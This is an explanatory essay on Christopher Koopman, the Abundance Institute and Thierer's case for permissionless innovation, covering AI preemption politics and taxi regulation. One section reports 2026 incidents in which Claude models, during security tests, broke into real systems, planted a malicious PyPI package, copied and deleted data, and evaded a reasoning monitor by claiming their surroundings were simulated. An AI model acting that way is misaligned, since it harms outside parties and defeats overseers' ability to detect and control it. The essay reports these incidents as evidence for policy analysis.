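# Christopher Koopman, the Abundance Institute and the Case for Permissionless Innovation

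## Koopman's career and the founding of the Abundance Institute

Christopher Koopman is an American lawyer and policy researcher who founded and runs the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit in Salt Lake City. The institute works to remove legal and cultural obstacles to new technologies, starting with AI and energy, and it opposes most new state regulation of AI.

Koopman supports what its advocates call permissionless innovation, the view that the law should allow new technologies and business models by default and put the burden of proof on those who would restrict them. The rival view, the precautionary principle, is that society should hold back a new technology until its makers show that it is safe enough. Americans also disagree about which level of government should write the rules for AI. That dispute is about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law or state law displaces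 local law.

Adam Thierer, who wrote with Koopman at the Mercatus Center in Virginia, is the better-known advocate of permissionless innovation. Koopman matters to the dispute over AI mainly because he has built an organisation, the Abundance Institute, around the theory. His staff write, hold events and speak at state capitols, and his head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, has testified on AI before both houses of Congress.

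### From Mercatus to Utah State

Koopman earned his first law degree at Ave Maria University and then an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, in law and economics at George Mason University in Virginia. Law and economics is the study of how legal rules affect costs and incentives. He also taught the subject at George Mason and was a senior research fellow and director of the Technology Policy Program at the university's Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. *Forbes* put him on its "30 Under 30" list for law and policy in 2016.

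Much of Koopman's work at the Mercatus Center had little to do with computers. The center's *Christopher Koopman* lists many publications on certificate-of-need laws, which require a hospital or clinic to get a state's approval before it opens or expands. He testified about these laws in West Virginia, South Carolina and New Hampshire. He also criticized taxi rules in Pennsylvania, craft brewing laws in Nebraska and occupational licensing in North Carolina. Certificate-of-need laws are a clear example of permission-first regulation, since the applicant has to show that the public needs a new facility before building it. Koopman had spent years arguing against such requirements before he led an institute with an AI programme.

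The list also includes testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee titled "Creating an Environment for Permissionless Innovation". The Abundance Institute's motto today closely resembles that title: "Creating an environment for emerging technologies to grow, develop, and thrive."

In 2018 Koopman moved his family to Utah to work at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre in Utah State University's business school. The University of Utah's profile *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* credits him with helping to launch the centre, but the centre's *About* page dates it to 2017, so it was already running when he arrived. He started as senior director of strategy and research and was executive director by June 2021. The centre worked on technology policy, immigration, endangered species, broadband and benefits for gig workers, and it treated its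 student researchers as staff.

When the Center for Growth and Opportunity announced his arrival, Koopman said that "policymakers in cities and states are taking the lead" in finding the policies the country needed. Yet at Mercatus he had put his name to a brief on short-term rentals of private homes, subtitled "A Call for State Preemption". The two positions are compatible if he cares about the content of a rule and not the level of government that makes it. A critic could fairly add that someone with that priority will praise local experiments that loosen rules and ask a higher level of government to override those that tighten them.

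Governor Spencer Cox appointed Koopman in 2021 to a four-year term on Utah's Personal Privacy Oversight Commission, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*. A speaker biography, TEDAI's *Christopher Koopman*, describes him as the commission's chairman. The post is consistent with his views because the commission deals with how government bodies handle personal data, and someone can want close oversight of the state's own databases and still oppose prior approval for private products.

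### The institute, its people and its money

The Abundance Institute gives 2024 as its founding year on its LinkedIn page. Explaining the founding, Koopman told the University of Utah that years of studying technology policy had left him with a choice between observing the problems and fixing them, and that "several of us decided to roll up our sleeves". He wants AI to have freedom similar to that of the World Wide Web in the early 1990s, which he remembers as growing explosively because government largely left it alone.

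Koopman says the institute advocates for "businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet". Established firms can pay lobbyists, whereas a company that nobody has founded cannot object to a rule that will prevent its founding. But the people whom a future product might injure have no lobby yet either, so Koopman's argument gives lawmakers a reason to consider unseen benefits but not to weigh them more heavily than unseen harms.

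On its own site the Abundance Institute lists four aims: to develop and assemble talent, to support a community of "optimists, founders, and innovators", to shape policy before emerging technologies go mainstream, and to turn the popular mood from pessimism to optimism. The third aim is the most distinctive. The institute's staff believe that the debate over AI would have gone better if friendlier conversations had started ten years earlier, and they want to start sooner with the next technologies. Much of the rest is cultural work. The University of Utah's profile recalls old warnings that bicycles caused appendicitis and that radio would soften the brain, and one of the institute's fellows, Louis Anslow, comes from the Pessimists Archive, which collects such scares. These examples show how easily people become alarmed, but they are weak evidence because a legislator can't use a list of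 only unfounded fears to judge which of today's fears are also unfounded.

The institute's staff came largely from the two organisations where Koopman had worked before. Eli Dourado, listed as the institute's chief economist in late 2024, came from Mercatus, which published his work on supersonic transport. Chilson practised telecommunications law before joining the Federal Trade Commission, where he became chief technologist. He then worked at the philanthropic network Stand Together and the Utah State centre before moving to the institute, according to *About Neil*, his biography as a House witness. Josh Smith, who leads the institute's energy work, ran research programmes at the Utah State centre, according to IEEE PES's *Josh T. Smith*. Three of the institute's senior people, including Koopman, had therefore worked at that centre.

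The Abundance Institute's funders are harder to identify. It is fair to ask Koopman in particular about them, since much of his case rests on the claim that established firms bend rules to their own advantage.

The older organisations have documented ties to Charles Koch, the industrialist who has financed libertarian causes for decades. InfluenceWatch's *Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation* lists Mercatus among the groups he founded or funded. The Charles Koch Foundation itself documents its tie to the Utah State centre in *The Center for Growth and Opportunity* (2021), an admiring profile among its "Impact Stories" that quotes Koopman as executive director. The profile gives no grant figure. It mentions that the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, criticised the centre's creation in 2017 and was citing its immigration research by 2020.

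The Charles Koch Foundation paid out $64.1 million in grants in 2024, according to its tax return, *2024 Form 990PF Public Disclosure Copy* (2025). Zeffy, a fundraising platform that compiles such data, lists 2024 grants of $2.5 million to Utah State University and $23.7 million to the George Mason University Foundation, the latter more than a third of the year's total. Neither entry names a centre, so they don't show how much reached Mercatus or Koopman's former colleagues in Logan.

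The evidence of Koch funding is even thinner for the Abundance Institute itself. LittleSis' *Neil Chilson*, an entry in a watchdog database of powerful people and organisations, calls the institute "Koch-backed" but cites no grant. The institute is not among the top nine recipients on Zeffy's 2024 list, though it could have received a smaller grant or money from another Koch-linked body such as Stand Together Trust. American law allows charities of its type to omit donors' names from their public tax returns. The institute also asks the public for tax-deductible donations. Koch funding is only a guess, though a plausible one given where the staff come from.

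In March 2025 the institute again gained a university partner, the University of Utah. Deseret News reported that the two would advise academic leaders, policymakers and innovators on the barriers that keep new technologies off the market, and would share knowledge of those technologies' "true risks and rewards", beginning with AI and energy. Koopman gave the example of electricity, saying that new power plants take five to fifteen years to get their permits and that AI will probably outpace that. The university says it supplies "credibility" and access to researchers who have run into regulation. These researchers know a great deal about how rules burden them, but an inquiry into "true risks" would also need people better placed to judge what the rules protect.

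### What "abundance" means, and the quarrel over AI

The institute's name ties it to a wider movement that most Americans know from *Abundance*, the book that the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson published in March 2025. That August, the political scientist Steven Teles tried to define the idea in *Varieties of Abundance*. He argues that its supporters all want to escape artificial scarcity by producing more of what people need instead of fighting over how to divide what there is. They also agree that the main obstacles are entrenched interests that use the rules to block newcomers and governments that can no longer carry out complex tasks. They differ widely on other matters, and Teles outlines six varieties of abundance.

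| Variety | What its supporters want |
|---|---|
| Red Plenty | Large state-led projects and strong unions |
| Cascadian Abundance | A rapid build-out of clean energy and dense, electrified cities |
| Liberal Abundance | A reformed government that can deliver on liberal promises; Klein and Thompson belong here |
| Moderate-Abundance Synthesis | More housing and energy, joined to moderation on crime and immigration, mostly within the Democratic Party |
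| Abundance Dynamism | Decentralised, privately financed innovation under a limited but capable state |
| Dark Abundance | Energy dominance and industrial revival, after the demolition of institutions its supporters think broken |

Permissionless innovation belongs to Abundance Dynamism, which Teles describes as a blend of abundance and libertarianism. Its adherents follow the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. They blame slow progress mainly on regulation, including caution at the Food and Drug Administration, noise rules that stopped supersonic flight across the continent, and the requirements added to nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island. In his passage on regulation, Teles links to Dourado's Mercatus paper on supersonic transport and an Abundance Institute article on nuclear regulation.

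Those links show shared ideas but are not enough to classify the institute, and Teles warns that his categories are ideal types that do not always match particular organisations. His dynamists, who admire Singapore and Denmark, want a smaller state but a well-paid, competent one. He stresses this point, but none of the institute's four aims concerns the competence of government, so the match is imperfect.

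Critics on the left distrust the "abundance" label. In *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), a release from the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, its director Jeff Hauser complained that interests in favour of deregulation had rushed to tie a "stale political agenda" to a fashionable idea after the Klein and Thompson book. Koopman's institute took the name a year before the book appeared, so the timing does not fit, but the complaint is more accurate about the agenda, which is older than the label.

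The abundance movement has split over AI. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, James Pethokoukis (2026) attacked calls for a permanent ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. Pethokoukis, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, writes as an insider. The month before, in a newsletter addressed to his "fellow pro-growth/progress/abundance Up Wingers", he had accused the AI safety establishment of printing "permission slips". He attributes support for a ban to an aversion across the political spectrum to the risk and disruption that economic dynamism brings.

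That explanation overlooks that some of the money behind abundance comes from people who favour economic growth and also take AI risk seriously. *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, 2025) presented a new programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which already had "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" among its focus areas. Believing that zoning boards block too much housing does not commit a funder to a view on whether a few AI systems might be dangerous enough to need a check before release.

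Dylan Gyauch-Lewis made the opposite complaint in The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, arguing that abundance advocates are too close to the AI industry. One example was Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman who lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle before she launched a centrist group aligned with the abundance agenda. In a reply quoted by the Revolving Door Project, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas said that developers have little trouble building data centres and so do not need a movement like the one for housing. Her reply answers one charge against abundance liberals, but it makes it harder to extend the housing argument to AI. The case for more housing starts from a shortage that rules created. If the computing industry is already building freely, advocates of lighter AI rules have to identify the barrier they mean.

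The Abundance Institute takes a position close to Pethokoukis's here. The libertarian magazine Reason's page of Neil Chilson's articles includes "Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You", his response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the page describes as a proposal to outlaw promising AI progress. The institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* is longer and more careful. It grants that "algorithmic systems can pose real threats" and that many critics have argued levelheadedly, but objects to the use of exaggerated fear to win extreme measures. Having conceded that some threats can be real, the institute cannot dismiss a proposed AI rule merely by pointing to the panic around it. Its staff have to say how much evidence of a threat would justify a rule.

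## Thierer's argument for permissionless innovation

The fullest answer from Koopman's side to the question of evidence is a book Adam Thierer wrote while he and Koopman were colleagues at Mercatus. Thierer has spent his career at free-market think tanks, including the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. By 2025 he was a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, which promotes free markets and limited government.

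### The default rule and the burden of proof

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) asks whether the creators of a new technology should need approval from public officials before they develop and deploy it, which he calls "the permission question." He thinks they generally should not. In his view, only a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society justifies stopping it in advance, and society can deal with other problems if and when they appear. In the expanded edition, Thierer (2016) adds that this rule is an aspiration and a starting point for debate, and that government may sometimes need to act early.

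The burden of proof matters most when little is known, as is usually the case with a new technology, because whoever bears it will probably lose. Thierer also describes the precautionary principle in its strictest form, which no inventor could satisfy because it requires developers to rule out any harm, even to cultural norms and traditions.

Many supporters of precaution ask for much less. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, says that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can accept that without asking anyone to prove a negative. There are also rules between Thierer's two poles, such as a duty to report accidents or submit to an audit, that regulate a product without forbidding it.

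### What worst-case planning costs

Thierer argues against planning for the worst case because it gives up benefits nobody can list in advance. He borrows from Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century French economist who complained that people judge a policy by its visible effects and ignore the unseen ones. Koopman uses the same idea when he defends businesses that don't exist yet.

One of Thierer's examples is Free World Dialup, an early internet telephone service. Its lawyers advised it to get clearance from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took 18 months to rule that the company was not a telecom provider. Skype's founders, who were abroad, launched without seeking clearance and gained a two-year head start. Free World Dialup later closed despite the favorable ruling. The story comes from Jonathan Askin, who was the company's counsel, and it is stronger evidence of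 harm to the company than to the public, since callers got much the same service from Skype.

The argument is stronger where a new product would replace a dangerous old one. Thierer relies here on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who attacked "trial without error", the demand to know how an experiment will turn out before running it. Wildavsky argued that existing hazards keep causing harm while people wait. When Thierer wrote, car crashes were killing more than 30,000 Americans a year, and driver error was the main cause of over 90 percent of crashes. Banning driverless cars until they are perfect would protect people from the cars' flaws but leave them exposed to the errors of human drivers.

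Thierer expects people to adapt to the errors that permissionless innovation produces. Their attitudes to a new technology typically pass from resistance to gradual adjustment and then acceptance, as they develop new habits, norms and fixes. In 1858 *The New York Times* complained that the telegraph was "too fast for the truth", and readers learned to live with fast news. Thierer calls this process muddling through and admits that it doesn't always go smoothly. Smartphones, for example, have made people safer in some ways, but they also endanger people who use them while driving. Some people are hurt or killed while society adapts, and the approach works as a policy only if others can learn from what happened to them.

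### Which remedies come first, and when the book allows precaution

Thierer describes a range of responses to a risk, from prohibition through preemptive regulation and "resiliency" (education, labelling, industry codes) to adaptation. He wants lawmakers to start at the adaptation end by being patient, teaching people to use the technology and encouraging companies to design for safety and privacy.

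If harm occurs, the next remedy is existing law. Tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, lets a firm sell a risky product without permission but makes it pay for the damage if a court finds it liable. This gives the firm a reason to be careful. Contract and property law also apply, as does the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. The commission's test for unfairness excludes speculative harms and requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits don't outweigh.

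Thierer would turn to new rules only after that, and he generally prefers disclosure requirements to restrictions. He thinks any new technology law should pass a strict benefit-cost analysis and expire after 18 months to two years unless lawmakers renew it. His approach relies heavily on the courts, but a lawsuit is a good remedy only when the victim knows about the injury and can trace it to a defendant with enough money to pay.

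The 2016 edition has a section on when precaution makes sense, which Thierer says was the main question he got about the first edition. He allows at least "a light version" of the precautionary principle for harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A table there adds that the harm should be highly probable. He also says the case for prudence is easier to make for human cloning and genetic experimentation, because they raise questions about what it means to be human.

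The five conditions look cumulative, but a few pages later Thierer writes that "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic" outcomes should concern policymakers. The exception covers more if one condition is enough, and his own examples, uranium and bazookas, favour this broader reading. Governments restrict uranium although most pieces of it are unlikely to hurt anyone soon. The restriction makes sense because the harm could be enormous. The benefit-cost analysis he recommends works the same way. It multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, so a 1 percent chance of killing 100,000 people counts as much as the certain loss of 1,000.

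### The internet of the 1990s

Thierer's main historical evidence is American internet policy. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that it was illegal to use ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, for anything that did not directly support government business. After officials opened the network to commerce in the early 1990s, websites, online shops and search engines multiplied, and none of their founders had to apply for a licence. In 1997 the Clinton administration made this approach official in its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that "the private sector should lead".

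This history shows that a technology can flourish without prior approval, and that what a ban prevents can go unnoticed for years. But several changes coincided, and public funding came first. ARPAnet was a Defense Department project, and entrepreneurs could later build on the internet partly because taxpayers had paid for that early work. The ban on commerce was a condition for using the government's own network. Thierer lists email among the innovations that took off once businesses arrived, but the 1982 handbook already had a rule about electronic mail.

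Congress also passed laws to protect the new industry. Section 230 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and Thierer thinks today's internet would probably not exist without it. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred discriminatory taxes on online commerce. If Section 230 was as important as he says, the lesson of the 1990s is that government helped the internet by passing laws as well as by standing aside.

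Thierer tells lawmakers to rely on lawsuits instead of permits, but his best example is an industry that Congress protected from many lawsuits. He answers that victims should sue the user who did the harm, not the intermediary. That works for a libel on a message board, but when an AI model composes the libel, there may be no other author to sue.

Thierer's second comparison is with Europe, which adopted a restrictive data protection directive in 1995. Twenty years later, 11 of the world's 15 most valuable internet companies were American and none was European. The people Thierer quotes to explain this gap also mention cultural differences, such as the stigma Europeans attach to business failure. His comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences from those of the directive.

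Andrew Maynard, who studies technology and risk at Arizona State University, has questioned the appeal of permissionless innovation for AI. The internet precedent gives some grounds for doubt, since a website in 1996 did little unless a person used it, while an AI agent can carry out a long series of actions without a person choosing each one. Thierer replies to such doubts that critics of every new technology insist that this time is different, and that they have kept being wrong. Their record is a good reason to discount vague fears, but a weaker reason to dismiss a specific difference that somebody can test.

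### The learning-period moratorium

In April 2025 Thierer applied his principle to AI in comments to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) said that Congress should ideally override state and local rules that obstruct interstate commerce in AI. Because he doubted that Congress could agree on a federal framework, his fallback was a "learning period moratorium" on certain new AI-specific rules at every level of government.

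He argued that the moratorium would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and give officials time to find out which problems deserve regulation. Existing consumer, civil rights and product safety laws would still apply. At a minimum, the moratorium would stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of "frontier" models, the largest and most advanced ones. He had in mind bills like California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

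To show urgency, Thierer pointed to the more than 900 AI bills that state legislators had introduced by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. But most bills never become law. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that 41 states enacted 107 AI laws in 2024. Most of these laws were narrow. 22 states acted against AI-generated child abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, and 16 set up bodies to study AI. Only Colorado had imposed broad duties on developers.

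Thierer cited two precedents for a pause, and neither fits well. The Internet Tax Freedom Act restricted taxes, not safety rules. It also began as a temporary measure, and Congress made it permanent in 2016, so a pause meant for learning can become permanent. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 held back federal safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft, who give informed consent. The government still licenses launches to protect everyone on the ground, and most people whom an AI system might injure are like those on the ground in that they have not consented to the risk.

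In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a much blunter measure, a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Thierer had proposed limits on new rules, but the House ban would also have suspended existing state laws. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The ten-year term is hard to reconcile with Thierer's book, in which he argues that technology laws should lapse within two years because technology changes so fast. A ten-year ban on rules relies on a prediction about how AI will develop just as much as a ten-year law would.

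Fu and Phillips-Robins object that when Congress has overridden state law on a new technology, it has typically put a federal rule in its place. It did so for air traffic in 1958, for car emissions in the 1960s and later for food labels, where it let states enforce the federal standard but not change it. They add that the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't bar states from legislating in a field unless a federal scheme regulates private conduct there.

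The tax act gives Thierer one counterexample, and the Carnegie study contains another. In 1978 Congress loosened federal control of airlines and barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services. But the federal government had closely regulated airlines for decades by then, so Congress knew a good deal about the rules it was removing. With AI, Congress would be blocking rules before anyone had tried many of them.

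Fu and Phillips-Robins do agree with Thierer that developing large models is a national business and the best candidate for federal rules. But they warn people on his side who want the federal government in charge that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have. Thierer attacks the FDA at length in his book.

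### Federal policy up to December 2026

After the Senate vote, the White House tried to override state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the sequence. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement saying that federal law would implicitly displace a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

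The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. In May 2026, while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement for the state's law that relies mainly on notices. The suits may have sped up the change, but Polis had voiced reservations about the original law when he signed it.

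Members of Congress have moved from proposing a plain moratorium to proposing a trade. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

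In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with duties that grow with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, states could not put new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that deploy AI and their protections for children.

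This follows the pattern Fu and Phillips-Robins found in earlier technologies, where a federal rule replaced the state ones. It also differs from a learning period, because the new duties would come before the evidence.

None of it was law by the start of December 2026. Saxena (2026) noted in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those bills had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. A Democratic majority takes over the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's sponsors are already rewriting it to protect stronger state rules. A floor would do very little to address Thierer's concern, since he wants to end the patchwork of state laws.

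### Errors that nobody can undo

Trial and error works only if someone notices the error and enough survives to try again. Events in 2026 tested both conditions. In its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but the testing partner had misconfigured its set-up and the connection was open. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard for such tests.

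In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. The table compares the incidents with Thierer's five conditions for precaution.

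| Condition | The 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Highly probable | Rare in any one test, likely over very many tests |
| Tangible | Yes: real intrusions and deleted records |
| Immediate | Yes: each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours |
| Irreversible | Partly: owners may restore deleted records but cannot recall copied data |
| Catastrophic | No |

The first row depends on what one counts. Anthropic found the first three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one intrusion in 100,000 runs would be 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^100,000, or about 99 percent. Runs of the same exercise are not really independent, so the figure is only illustrative. Still, a developer testing at this scale can expect to see events that are very unlikely in any single run.

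On the strict reading, Thierer's exception does not cover these incidents, because they were not catastrophic. He could also argue that they show trial and error working. Breaking into computers is already illegal, and the injured companies can sue. Anthropic told the affected parties, added new tests and signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

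A licence to release models might not have helped either, since all four incidents happened in testing before release. Anthropic thinks proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them. But isolation would not cover every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a British government test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

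The weak point in this defence is how long the errors went unnoticed. Anthropic did not find one January 2026 intrusion until August. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When it later tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The public knows about these failures because Anthropic investigated and published its findings. A duty to report such incidents would fit Thierer's preference for disclosure over restriction, but his moratorium could have delayed that duty because it would be a new AI-specific rule.

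The exception also suits dangers that people already understand, such as uranium, but it may apply too late to a new technology, because the first solid evidence that a catastrophe is probable and immediate may be the catastrophe itself. The companies that Claude broke into could change their passwords and restore their backups, and Anthropic could rewrite its tests. A lawmaker who waits for all five of Thierer's conditions is counting on the first serious accident being as easy to recover from.

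## Koopman's argument that regulation protects established firms

Koopman thinks established companies usually shape the rules against new products and use them to keep rivals out. A lawmaker who is convinced that a product is dangerous therefore still has to consider who will shape the rule against it. Koopman developed this argument at Mercatus in his work on taxis and ride-hailing apps.

### How a consumer rule becomes a barrier

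Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer (2015) begin *The Sharing Economy and Consumer Protection Regulation* with the usual economic case for regulating a trade, which is that the seller knows more than the buyer (asymmetric information). Someone who hails a cab in the street, for example, can't tell a careful driver from a reckless one. In the early twentieth century many American cities responded by restricting who could run a cab and what they could charge.

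Koopman and his co-authors argue that such rules outlive their purpose because of regulatory capture, in which established firms come to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Their reasoning comes from public choice, the branch of economics that studies how officials and lobbyists respond to incentives. Suppose a cap on the number of cabs costs each of a million riders $5 a year and brings ten cab companies $400,000 each. Hardly any riders will attend a hearing over $5, but every company will send a lawyer. The riders lose $5 million in total and the companies gain $4 million. The $1 million difference is value lost on rides that people would have taken at a lower price, which economists call deadweight loss. Whatever the companies spend on lobbying to keep the cap is a further waste, known as rent-seeking.

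Regulators can come to favour established firms without being bribed, because they depend on the industry for technical knowledge and may later want jobs there. The rules also tend to multiply. Once a regulator fixes prices, firms compete on quality and then ask the regulator to limit that too. Alfred Kahn, an economist and former regulator, joked that the complete airline regulator would end up specifying the size of the sandwiches. Washington and New York made all cabs use the same colours, which left companies with little reason to build a reputation for good service.

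Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer (2015) give the most blatant example in *The Sharing Economy*, their comments to the Federal Trade Commission. The District of Columbia's council once considered a bill that would have forced ride-hailing firms to charge at least five times the taxi fare. Its drafters said they wanted a service that "does not directly compete with or undercut taxicab service", a goal with no obvious benefit to passengers.

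Most cases are less clear. In *Like Uber, But for Local Governmental Policy*, Rauch and Schleicher observe that consumer, labour and neighbourhood activists campaigned for restrictions alongside the taxi and hotel companies. The 2015 paper explains such alliances with the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups gained from bans on Sunday liquor sales, and the Baptists made the bans respectable. But the activists may still be right, because a rule can enrich taxi owners and also keep cars with bad brakes off the road. A list of a rule's supporters is therefore not enough to show that it fails the public.

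### The evidence on prices and entry

The 2015 paper is mostly theory, and its evidence is thin. Its main evidence on entry compares New York's 12,799 licensed cabs in 2006 with 21,000 in 1931, when the city had about a million fewer people. The cap clearly held supply down, though the Depression had inflated the 1931 figure by pushing many jobless men into driving cabs.

For evidence on prices, Koopman and his co-authors cite a 1997 study by Robert Crandall and Jerry Ellig of five industries that the federal government had deregulated: natural gas, long-distance telephone service, airlines, trucking and railways. According to Reason's *Electrifying Possibilities*, Crandall and Ellig estimated that customers were saving close to $60 billion a year. Airfares fell by nearly a third after inflation between 1977 and 1987, and rail rates fell by 44 percent in the decade after deregulation. These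 are large drops, even if some of the fall in airfares came from cheaper fuel. They support removing controls on prices and entry, but they are much weaker evidence against inspecting cars or checking drivers' records, and airlines still had to satisfy federal safety inspectors after deregulation.

The paper also cites a poll in which 93 percent of economists agreed that competition from Uber and Lyft raises consumer welfare. But the economists were judging a statement in which the apps competed with taxis "on equal footing regarding genuine safety and insurance requirements" and were free only of limits on prices and routes. Agreeing with that statement is therefore compatible with wanting a city to inspect every car.

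Koopman returned to taxis a year later with stronger evidence. *Rethinking Taxi Regulations* (Farren, Koopman and Mitchell, 2016) counted 33 procedures and up to $2,643 in costs for one person to run one cab in the District of Columbia. A new driver needed three letters of recommendation, and a new company needed an office. The paper compares this with starting a small business, which took 12 procedures in China and 20 in Bolivia. The comparison is a little unfair, because eight of the 33 are rules for cabs already on the road, such as carrying change. Without those the count is 25, still more than Bolivia's.

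Later evidence better supports the claim that the old limits hurt riders. Mitchell and Farren cite a study of Portland, Oregon, where the whole market for hired rides was over 60 percent larger four months after the apps arrived. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of what riders gained. Uber raises its prices in small steps when demand is high, so riders in nearly identical conditions sometimes see different fares. Cohen and colleagues compared how many of these riders accepted, and used this to estimate how much more a ride was worth to people than they paid. They put the gain from UberX, the company's basic service, at $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015, or about $1.60 for every dollar spent.

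Two of the study's authors worked for Uber, but its method is sound. The estimate doesn't show how much of the gain came from escaping taxi rules and how much from a better way of finding a car. It also leaves out the costs to everyone else on the road.

### What ratings can replace

Koopman and his co-authors accept that the original information problem was real, but they think the internet "largely solves" it through reputational feedback, meaning ratings and reviews that tell buyers and sellers whom to trust. A driver who cheats a passenger picked up on the street will probably never see that passenger again, but on an app the next customer can learn of the complaint. Riders can also check the route by GPS, and because the company holds their card details, drivers carry less cash and know whom they are picking up.

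Since the apps do this without a licensing board, Koopman and his coauthors want cities to treat taxis and newcomers equally by "deregulating down," which means relaxing the old rules for taxis instead of extending them to Uber. Like Thierer, they rely on insurance, contracts and lawsuits to deal with any remaining problems.

Ratings work best for things a passenger can see. A rider notices rudeness or a long detour but not worn brakes, and usually learns about a driver's insurance only after a crash. Scores also bunch at the top. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers (2015), in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, found that nearly 95 percent of the properties they studied averaged 4.5 or 5 stars. Some of these high scores may be deserved, since bad hosts leave. But if almost every host scores close to five, the scores are little help in choosing between two hosts.

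Ratings don't stop people from using the wrong information, such as race, either. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) sent about 6,400 Airbnb hosts booking requests from invented guests who differed only in their names. Hosts accepted 42 percent of requests from guests with distinctively African American names and 50 percent from guests with distinctively white names. The invented guests had no reviews. Good reviews might have narrowed the gap, but every guest starts without any. Taxi drivers have also discriminated by race, but a city can punish a licensed driver for refusing a fare, while a host who declines a request may never have to give a reason.

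The boldest claim in the 2015 paper is that these market-made tools, unlike regulators, "cannot be captured". This overlooks the companies that own them. Uber decides what riders see, how the scores work and which drivers to drop. In *The Taking Economy*, Calo and Rosenblat (2017) argue that the real problem with such platforms is their advantage in information and power over the people who use them, and they propose updating consumer protection law to address it. A platform that arranges its ratings to suit itself is looking after its own business, and doesn't betray a public duty as a regulator does by favouring taxi companies.

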